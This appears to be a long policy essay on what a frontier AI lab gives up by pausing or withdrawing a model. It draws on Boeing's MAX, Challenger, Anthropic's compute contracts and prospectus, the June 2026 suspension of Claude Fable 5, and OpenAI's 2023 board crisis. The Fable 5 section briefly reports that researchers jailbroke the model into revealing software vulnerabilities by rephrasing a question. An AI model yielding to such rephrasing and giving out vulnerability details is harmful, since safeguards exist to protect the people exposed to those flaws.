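After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still valid. It recommended that pilots learn about the system from printed material alone, which was even less training than before. In December 2018, three months before the second crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, saying it lacked the data to justify grounding it.

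Boeing's response to the first crash may have been escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw tested 240 business students to see whether people invest more in a failing course of action when they chose it themselves. Each student played a financial executive at a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, and the other half learned that a previous executive had already chosen. Staw then told some students in each half that the chosen division had since done well, and the rest that it had done badly. Finally, every student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

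Students who had made the first choice themselves and then learned that it had failed gave their division about $13 million on average. Each of the other three groups gave the previously chosen division less than $10 million. Students who inherited a failing division had seen the same bad results, so a struggling division's need for money cannot explain why those responsible for the choice gave more.

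*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, 2012), a meta-analysis of several decades of research, found that people tend to escalate more when they were personally responsible for the original decision and when they have already spent more. The meta-analysis matters because one experiment with students and imaginary money would be weak evidence about executives.

The idea fits Boeing after the first crash better than it fits Challenger. Mulloy had waived the launch constraint himself, so he was personally responsible for the earlier flights, but they had all returned safely and he was extending what looked like a success. Boeing, however, defended its own design after receiving terrible news about it. Fear of lawsuits or a sincere belief that the pilots were at fault could also have led Boeing to do this.

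### When continuing is rational

Continuing with a troubled project isn't always a mistake. Michael Bowen argued in *The Escalation Phenomenon Reconsidered* (1987) that people in these experiments often receive ambiguous feedback, and that persisting can be a reasonable response to it. Stopping can also be expensive. Suppose a company has spent $100 million on a project, needs another $40 million to finish it, and expects it to bring in $30 million. If stopping is free, the company should stop, since finishing would lose a further $10 million. But if stopping means paying customers $20 million in penalties, the company should finish, since it would lose $10 million instead of $20 million. The $100 million already spent doesn't affect either decision.

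Boeing's rebate was a penalty of this kind. Avoiding a payment of up to $391 million needs no psychological explanation. However, Boeing had created that cost itself by signing the contract almost five years before the FAA ruled on training. A calculation that counts the rebate but not the danger to passengers is rational only from the company's point of view.

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. If people are defending their own decisions, the company can have someone who did not make the original decision decide whether to continue. That does not help if the problem is a real penalty, because the new person would face it too. The company then has to change the contract or refuse such terms in the first place.

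### What carries over to an AI lab

An AI lab could use both remedies. In May 2024, the OpenAI leaders who had set GPT-4o's launch date were also the people who could move it, an arrangement that Staw's experiment gives labs reason to avoid. A lab could also check whether any of its customer contracts make a payment depend on the outcome of a safety review.

The teleconference is an even closer parallel, because a manager who asks evaluators to prove that a model is dangerous puts them in the same position as Thiokol's engineers, whatever the lab's written policy requires. NASA's launch director never received Thiokol's original recommendation, so one precaution is to send the evaluators' original recommendation to whoever makes the final decision, even if their managers later withdraw it.

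The Challenger engineers' rule would be harder to apply to frontier AI. They wanted to launch only within the range of conditions in which the shuttle had already flown. A frontier model is meant to be more capable than any earlier model, so almost every release would fall outside the range of past experience. A lab would instead have to rely on a review that it had set in advance.

NASA had to launch Challenger at a particular hour, and waiting for a warmer day would have removed the danger without any further work. An AI lab can usually release a model on any day it likes, so its deadlines are more often its own choice, but delaying a release helps only if somebody uses the time to test or change the model. A lab can also release a model to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong, as OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, whereas NASA could not recall Challenger after launch.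 This makes some releases less risky, but doesn't help if the harm is quick or irreversible.

Hindsight is a problem here, as it was with the GPT-4o testers' misgivings. Inquiries open after disasters, and each of the six waivers before Challenger was followed by a safe flight, so a lab cannot use these cases to estimate how likely any particular warning is to be right.

Boeing could not sell the MAX until the FAA had certified it, and AI labs face no equivalent requirement. An outside body that can refuse approval is valuable because it does not lose the sale if it refuses. But it depends on the company for information, and it can give the company a reason to hide things, as Boeing's treatment of MCAS shows. The FAA delegated part of its work to Boeing's own employees, and 39% of those who responded to a 2016 company survey reported "undue pressure". Even after the crashes, Boeing "inappropriately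 influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

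## Anthropic's reserved compute and the cost of a pause

Anthropic must pay most of its suppliers of computing power, or *compute*, whether or not it trains anything, whereas Boeing would have owed Southwest a rebate only if regulators had required more pilot training. Anthropic described these obligations in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 and in amendments on 2 and 10 November. The disclosures allow a rough estimate of what a pause would cost and help test the claim that a lab with so much compute on order has to keep training.

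### How a lab reserves compute

Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips. Colossus 1, a data centre that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, holds more than 220,000, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Few suppliers can provide that much capacity at short notice, so Anthropic usually books it 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Anthropic therefore commits to the capacity long before it has any evidence about the model that will use it, much as OpenAI's leaders set GPT-4o's launch date before testing began.

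Payment for reserved compute generally starts on delivery. Nscale, a data-centre company, can bill Anthropic only for delivered capacity that Anthropic has accepted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Signing a contract may therefore cost little at first, but once the bills start, they continue for years.

Several of the largest contracts are take-or-pay. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference, which Mint's *Explained* calls a "true-up". Its contract with Google has similar terms.

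Anthropic's commitment to Amazon averages about $0.9 billion a month over ten years. If the minimum applies only to the ten-year total, Anthropic could make up for a short pause by using more later. SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI, instead charges a monthly fee, and if its chips sit idle for a month, Anthropic cannot use that month's capacity later.

The table shows the main contracts in the October prospectus, as Tom's Hardware lists them.

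| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, with more capacity from 2027 | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice after initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
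| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Mostly only if Lambda fails to secure a site or deliver on time |
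| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

SpaceXAI is the only supplier here that Anthropic can leave simply by giving notice.

### Suppliers that are also investors

Many of these suppliers also finance Anthropic. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion, with an option to add up to $20 billion, and Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over a decade, as Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports. AMD agreed to supply chips and buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock. Anthropic also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some of the money suppliers invest may therefore return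 to them as payment for compute.

Amazon will lend up to $15 billion of this financing in $5 billion instalments, conditional on the parties reaching milestones for computing capacity. Mint describes these as milestones for Anthropic to meet, whereas Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes them as deliveries by Amazon. Both accounts tie the loans to how much capacity is available, and neither mentions a requirement to train a model.

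A supplier with a take-or-pay contract is still paid during a short pause. A long pause that damaged Anthropic's ability to pay would be a greater risk to the supplier. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, Broadcom has guaranteed part of the value of equipment that a new financing company will lease to Anthropic, and could lose up to about $43 billion if Anthropic defaulted.

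The suppliers have little formal power over a decision to pause. Amazon has no votes or board seat, and its stake cannot exceed 12%. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says its non-voting Class N shares belong primarily to "strategic business partners". The suppliers could have more informal influence, because 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic warns investors that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. This warning is general and doesn't show that any supplier has pressed Anthropic to keep training.

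### What the published totals count

In September, Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* gives the amounts for six suppliers:

- Broadcom: about $161.2 billion
- Google: at least $111.1 billion
- Amazon: $110 billion
- SpaceXAI, then called xAI: up to $84.5 billion
- Microsoft: $31.4 billion
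- AMD: more than $20 billion

Anthropic said about 80% of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft together account for almost exactly that share of the total.

The total rose as Anthropic signed more contracts. A draft prospectus that the *Wall Street Journal* saw in October put it above $600 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. The prospectus Anthropic published later that month left the total blank, so journalists added up the contracts. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reported up to $807 billion, and Tom's Hardware gave a range of $782–807 billion.

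About $139 billion of the increase from $518 billion to $807 billion came from Nscale, Lambda and larger contracts with SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Google. The other $125–150 billion was an estimate for Google chips that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out that the $807 billion figure combines commitments with potential spending, so it does not measure fixed debts.

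On 2 November Anthropic gave the previously blank total as $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, a Reuters report in The Standard. This total excludes the estimated $125–150 billion for Google chips and the AMD deal, because neither has a fixed dollar commitment. National Law Review puts the excluded payments at $150–175 billion.

The contracts that appear in both the press tally and Anthropic's total come to about $643 billion, using an updated figure of $121 billion for Google. Roughly $250 billion of Anthropic's total therefore comes from other commitments. That remainder would be larger if Anthropic counted less than the full $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, which is a maximum. The other commitments probably include long data-centre leases, because the spending runs to 2045, nine years after the Amazon contract ends. Cape Fear Advisors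 found one twenty-year lease, for a site in Kentucky, in a supplier's accounts.

The amendment also has a table of obligations totaling about $320 billion, which National Law Review treats as part of the $895.4 billion. On 10 November Anthropic raised the overall total to $900.9 billion.

A two-week pause would cost far less than these totals. Anthropic would owe most of the money even if it never paused, and much of the capacity does not exist yet. The cost depends on how much delivered capacity would sit idle, for how long, and what else Anthropic could do with it.

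### Calculating the cost

The cost of a pause can be written as:

C(T) = T × [F × (1 − r) + m] + K

- **T** is the length of the pause in months.
- **F** is the fixed monthly fee for the capacity that the paused work would have used.
- **r** is the share of that fee the lab recovers by using the capacity for something else.
- **m** is the profit margin lost each month because of the delay.
- **K** is any one-off penalty.

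F × (1 − r) is the monthly value of capacity that the lab pays for but does not use. Anthropic owes the fee whether or not it pauses, so unlike Boeing's rebate, the fee doesn't penalize the safer choice. But if Anthropic later has to rent the same amount of capacity again to do the postponed work, the wasted fee becomes a real expense. A lab that paid only for the chips it used would save money during a pause, which could help offset the costs of the delay, but take-or-pay terms remove that saving.

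Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should be in December 2026. Suppose all of that capacity would have been training one model, and Anthropic pauses the training for half a month. If the chips stand idle, the cost before accounting for m and K is 0.5 × $3.1 billion = $1.55 billion. If Anthropic recovers 80% of the fee for that half month, the cost is $1.55 billion × 0.2 = $0.31 billion.

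The same calculation gives these costs for longer pauses. Six weeks is the length of the delay to pretraining that Anthropic announced in November.

| Length of pause | Nothing recovered | 50% recovered | 80% recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half a month | $1.55 billion | $0.78 billion | $0.31 billion |
| Six weeks | $4.3 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Three months | $9.3 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.9 billion |

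These are illustrations, not estimates of what Anthropic's own delay cost. Anthropic probably would not use all of SpaceXAI's capacity to train one model, and the recovery rates are assumptions. Chips from other suppliers could also sit idle, which would add to the cost.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $5.65 billion a month. SpaceXAI's full monthly fee would be 55% of that monthly revenue, and nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in an average month that quarter. Leaving the SpaceXAI capacity completely idle for half a month would therefore waste about 27% of a month's revenue. If Anthropic recovered 80% of that cost, the loss would fall to about 5%. Even the larger loss looks affordable, since Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit at the end of September.

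The margin lost to delayed growth may matter more than the idle chips. Anthropic's average monthly revenue rose by about $1.8 billion between the second and third quarters, or roughly $0.6 billion each month. If a half-month pause delayed all this growth by half a month, Anthropic would earn about $0.3 billion less in each later month until it caught up. In the first half of the year, it kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving customers, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, the lost margin would be about $0.2 billion a month, or $2.4 billion if catching up took a year.

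This estimate is pessimistic because Anthropic's revenue also grows between model releases. But the estimate shows that a delay can keep costing money after the pause ends. The formula counts m only during the pause, so a lab using it should include any later losses in K.

A lab could compare the cost of a pause with the harm it expects the pause to prevent. Suppose pausing for half a month of extra work would reduce the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. At a cost of $0.31 billion, the pause would be worthwhile if the accident would cause more than $31 billion of harm. At $1.55 billion, the threshold would be $155 billion. Both thresholds count harm to everyone, not just to Anthropic.

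### Other uses for the chips

Anthropic could probably put much of its capacity to other uses during a pause. It manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes software that Anthropic built to distribute work across chips from different makers. Customers also want more computing than Anthropic can supply. In the third quarter, Anthropic took on $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more per unit than its long-term contracts. If chips freed by a pause replaced some of that short-term compute, Anthropic could save more than it pays for the freed chips.

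But customers could not immediately use all of this capacity. Serving them cost Anthropic about $0.4 billion a month in compute in the first half of 2026. To recover 80% of SpaceXAI's fee, Anthropic would need to find other work worth about $2.5 billion a month, roughly six times as much. Demand has grown since then, but customers would be unlikely to fill that much capacity within two weeks.

Anthropic would therefore need to use most of the chips for research. Training, research and internal use took up at least 66% of its compute in the first half of 2026. If it paused only one model's pretraining, researchers could use the chips for smaller experiments, to improve existing models or to run safety tests, and r could be high. If it stopped all work meant to make models more capable, only customers and safety researchers could use the chips, and r would fall.

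A lab could also recover nearly the whole fee by training a different frontier model on the same chips, but that would defeat the purpose of most pauses. Safety research may be worth doing even if it brings in no money, so whether it counts as recovering the fee depends on how much the lab values the research. Researchers can make better use of two unexpected weeks of spare capacity if they already have useful experiments planned.

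Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute between these uses, so outsiders cannot calculate r. That makes it hard to check a lab's claim that a particular pause would be too expensive.

### Giving notice

For a longer pause, Anthropic could try to reduce F by ending a contract, such as the one with SpaceX. In a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX originally disclosed a fee of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side able to leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, then said that the notice period applied only after a 180-day lease, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*.

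The companies later expanded the agreements, whose initial periods now end in January and March 2027. Anthropic's amendment of 10 November kept the 90-day notice term, according to Infobae. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as each initial period ended, the agreements would end in about late April and late June 2027. Even if Anthropic paid the full $3.1 billion a month from December to the end of June, the total would be less than $22 billion, far below the $120.5 billion maximum.

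The 90-day notice period makes this right useless for a short pause. A six-week pause would end before the notice period did, and leaving the capacity idle throughout that period could cost $9.3 billion. Anthropic might also struggle to get the capacity back. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* notes that SpaceX can cancel too, and Musk has said SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, although he expected the opposite. Cancelling therefore makes sense only if Anthropic expects to need less compute for a long time.

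Most of the other contracts do not offer even this option. It might also be harder to find another user for the Google-designed chips that Broadcom produces than for SpaceXAI's Nvidia chips. Andrew Giudici of KBRA, a ratings agency, told Fortune that fewer potential users could take over the Google-designed chips.

### An obligation to train or to earn

The newsletter Memorandum argues that a lab that stops making commitments to reserve compute "does not pause gracefully". It says the lab would fall behind its competitors, lose customers and talent, and eventually lose the capacity to do safety research. That may be true of a lab that stops reserving compute altogether, but Anthropic can delay one training run without cancelling its contracts.

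The reported terms require Anthropic to pay for compute, but not to train models with it. The interest rate on Broadcom's financing similarly depends on revenue, not on whether Anthropic keeps training. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom to help pay for leased equipment, normally at 9% interest. If it misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, which would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. Anthropic could miss those conditions without pausing training, and a pause would trigger the higher rate only if it reduced revenue enough.

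During a short training pause, Anthropic can keep earning from the models it has already released. A long pause would be harder to sustain because its commitments grow quickly. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, or $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. From then until the end of 2030, the commitments average about $9.7 billion a month. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

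Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments to it than it has made to its suppliers. Usage-based sales made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and five customers provided about a quarter of the total. Muppidi and Hirsch note that many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. If a rival released a much better model while Anthropic was pausing, those customers could leave quickly, but Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers for years.

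Reserved compute therefore pressures Anthropic to keep its products competitive, and the pressure grows the longer a pause lasts. The reservations are much weaker evidence that Anthropic had to start a particular training run on a particular day. Managers who say the contracts left them no choice should be able to show how much capacity would have sat idle and why nobody else could have used it.

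If several labs paused together, Anthropic would have less reason to fear losing customers to a better model, so m would fall. It would still owe the same fees for compute, so an agreement between labs would not remove the cost entirely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow the pace of AI development only if the rest of the industry does too. The formula suggests a commercial reason for that position, since a joint pause would cost Anthropic less than pausing alone.

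### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has made commitments on a similar or larger scale, but outsiders know less about the terms because it has filed its prospectus only confidentially. Reuters compares Anthropic's original $518 billion with Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure plan. OpenAI expects to share Stargate's costs with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, so its share should be less than $500 billion. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That figure is a year old and may include plans that OpenAI can change, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion.

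OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly worried that the company might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if its revenue did not grow fast enough. Anthropic's contracts also mainly require it to pay money. The need for revenue could still make a pause harder to propose, particularly one that would delay a product the company was counting on for income. Even so, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 while they had large compute commitments, so those commitments did not make stopping impossible.

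## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and what customer contracts require

Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers require it to pay for compute, but not to train models. Its contracts with customers could still put pressure on it to release a model on time or keep one running. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline with almost no warning, which gives some idea of what a lab owes its customers when a model becomes unavailable.

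### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had made generally available, on 9 June 2026. A few customers also got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

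The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours because, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* explains, it could not sort its users by nationality in real time. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

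Customers kept access to every other Anthropic model, including Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told them about the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), where it apologised for the disruption and called the matter a misunderstanding. It said it was working to restore access as soon as possible but gave no date. Customers whose software called Fable 5 had to switch to another model or turn the feature off.

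Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that researchers at Amazon got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon took the finding to the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, so a company with a large financial stake in Anthropic's growth helped bring about the suspension.

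The White House called the jailbreak "very serious" but kept its evidence classified. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the jailbreak was without seeing the evidence.

On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls, in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own platforms, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed with the department to block jailbreaks by adding new guardrails and classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. The two therefore seem to have negotiated the restart condition during the suspension.

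The suspension was a fairly mild test of how much customers depend on a model, because they had used Fable 5 for only three days. Withdrawing a model they had relied on for a year would have been more disruptive. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams that had planned for losing a model barely noticed, while "everyone else had to scramble". ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* also cites a poll of 500 US executives by the software company Zapier, which found that 47% of businesses would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service overnight. However, losing a supplier's whole service is much worse than losing two new models.

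### What the contracts promise

Some contracts commit the supplier to a minimum uptime, the share of the time that a service is available. A supplier that falls short usually credits the customer's bill. In 2025 OpenAI promised 99.9% uptime to customers on its Scale Tier, who bought capacity in advance, and Anthropic set a target of 99.5% for its similar Priority Tier. Over a 30-day month, 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime and 99.5% allows 3.6 hours.

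Eighteen days offline would far exceed either limit if the promise covered that particular model and made no exception for legal orders. Credits make an outage more expensive for a lab, but they don't forbid it from switching a model off. A customer who can move to another of the lab's models may not be entitled to credits.

Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. But its standard commercial terms that year allowed it to suspend access much faster if there was a risk to its services or if the law prohibited it from providing them. OpenAI's terms also allowed suspension for legal and security reasons.

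These clauses fit a government order better than a lab's own worry that its model is dangerous. A lab that withdrew a model on its own judgement might have to argue that the danger counted as a risk to the service. It could also cite its standard terms, which do not guarantee uninterrupted access. Customers might dispute this, but they would probably seek refunds or credits rather than try to make the lab restore the model.

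None of these terms requires a lab to release a new model, because they cover services that customers already have. A lab can therefore delay a new model without breaking its standard terms, even if customers expected the model that week. Large customers negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly private, and some of those may promise access to a new model by a certain date.

### Customers who can leave

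Anthropic depends heavily on a few large customers. Its two largest each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to ITPro. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026), citing a draft of the prospectus, reports that two customers provided about 20% in the first half of 2026. The New Republic says many people believe these two are SpaceX and Microsoft, which also supply Anthropic with compute.

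This dependence is declining as a share of revenue. No customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the two largest could not have provided more than 20%. In dollars, however, they matter more. Twenty percent of first-half revenue was about $3.3 billion, compared with about $1.1 billion from the two largest customers in all of 2025.

Freedom Bunker reports that many of the large buyers have no long-term contract, although the reported figures do not include a count. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* described Anthropic's mostly usage-based revenue as repeatable but "not necessarily contractual". Some buyers may prefer to avoid long-term contracts, since Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to resist them.

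A customer without a long-term contract has less power to demand that a model stay online but can leave more easily. A lab therefore has good reason to fear losing such customers, even though it has few duties to them. If a customer that provided 10% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue left, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion a quarter, even if it had broken no contract.

This fear could affect release decisions. According to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express, Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. If managers believe that, they may see a delay as a threat to the business even when no customer has a right to the model.

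But customers have not left in large numbers. Companies that already used Anthropic's products were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to the retention figure in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract in early 2026 after it refused to give the military unrestricted use of Claude, but the whole contract was worth less than 2% of its second-quarter revenue. Anthropic told a court that the wider dispute put billions of dollars at risk, yet its revenue kept growing quickly.

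*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the refusal may even have helped Anthropic's business, because customers could see it and many of them want a supplier they trust. Customers cannot easily see a decision to hold back a training run and would notice only that a rival had a better model, so a lab may get much less credit for that kind of caution.

### Ball's argument about the earning period

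While Fable 5 was still offline, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave another commercial reason to avoid delays. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that labs spend enormous sums on training a frontier model and recoup much of the money in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay therefore shortens the period in which a lab can recoup its costs.

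Suppose Fable 5 would have earned high margins for three months before a rival released something equally good. If the rival's release date stays the same, an 18-day suspension removes about a fifth of that period. If the rival is delayed by the same 18 days, Fable 5 still gets its full three months. Ball's argument therefore applies best to a lab that stops alone.

It also applies best to a model that is ready for release. Discovering a problem at the final safety check is especially expensive because the lab would give up profits by waiting.

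The suspension fell almost entirely in the second quarter, which ended on 30 June. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $11.56 billion, more than double the first quarter's roughly $4.7 billion and above a reported projection of $10.9 billion. Its operating income was $974 million, compared with a projected $559 million. Anthropic beat both projections despite the suspension, although it might have earned more without it.

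Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If Fable 5 would have added 10% to that, the company lost about $230 million over 18 days, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The 10% is an assumption, because Anthropic has not published revenue for each model. Some customers presumably used Opus 4.8 instead, which would have reduced the loss.

The third quarter was weaker, even though Fable 5 was available throughout. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth slowed to 47% and Anthropic returned to an operating loss. Anthropic named its short-term compute as a main cause of the $567 million loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The suspension could have slowed growth if it led some customers to switch to other providers or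 delay adopting Fable 5.

Mowshowitz offers other explanations for the slower growth. He thinks customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and Fable 5 had a data retention problem. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could study and stop jailbreaks, and admitted that this had "real costs for us with customers". That safeguard applied for the whole quarter, so it may have cost Anthropic more than the 18 days offline did.

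If Mowshowitz is right that a stronger rival hurt Anthropic, this supports Ball's claim that a lead in AI is short-lived. But the revenue figures suggest that a lab with other popular models and fast-growing demand can manage without a new model for two or three weeks, so they do not show that every week of delay is very costly. A lab with one important product and slower growth might find such a delay harder to manage.

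### Ordered and chosen stops

A government order gives a lab a better excuse for not meeting its commitments to customers than a voluntary withdrawal does. Contracts often have a force majeure clause, which releases a company from its duties when the law or an event outside its control prevents it from performing them. A lab that chooses to withdraw a model cannot easily claim that the withdrawal was outside its control. The difference matters mainly for released models with firm service promises, since a lab that delays an unreleased model usually hasn't promised to provide it.

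The order also let Anthropic blame the government. Anthropic told customers that it disagreed with the decision, and dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the disputed capability as normal for a model that writes secure code. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 by choice over the same jailbreak, it would have had to explain why it released the model three days earlier. But David Linthicum, a cloud analyst interviewed by Roytburg, said Anthropic hurt itself most by fighting with the government.

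Anthropic was legally required to obey the order, so nobody there had to choose between safety and sales. The suspension shows that Anthropic could switch off a flagship model within hours, three days after its launch and while preparing to sell shares, but it is weak evidence that the company's leaders would do so voluntarily. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also points out that the government acted after release, using its own reading of export law. A pause commitment is meant to take effect earlier, under conditions the lab has already accepted.

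The order's immediate effect on rivals was similar to that of a voluntary pause. It covered only Anthropic's models, so OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 was offline. But Linthicum thought the order might make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model, for fear of the same treatment, and might push foreign customers towards AI from their own countries. A voluntary pause at Anthropic would give OpenAI no reason to fear a shutdown and would give foreign customers less reason to distrust American suppliers in general.

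A government could remove much of the competitive disadvantage that Ball described by applying the same rule to every lab. Anthropic said it supports government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but that applying the standard used against Fable 5 to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If Anthropic is right, a common rule based on that standard would keep useful models off the market over minor flaws.

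## Staff equity and investors in OpenAI's 2023 board reversal

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. It had a clear legal right to do so, but it reinstated him within five days. Staff and investors had no vote, yet they prevailed because OpenAI could not carry on without them. The Commerce Department had an equally clear legal right to issue its order against Claude Fable 5, and that order held until the department lifted it because nobody at Anthropic could overturn it.

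### Five days in November

OpenAI was then a non-profit whose board controlled a subsidiary that raised money and sold products. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, and Altman had helped design this arrangement to shield the company from market incentives. Microsoft, the main investor, had no seat on the board. A majority of the directors could remove the chief executive without anyone else's consent.

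On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day.

Many employees were about to sell shares in a tender offer that the investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging. The offer valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Shares worth $3 million at the offer price would have been worth about $1 million at the earlier valuation, and perhaps nothing if the company collapsed.

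Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Hours later Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. It also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff, and Microsoft's chief technology officer promised to match their pay.

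On Monday employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

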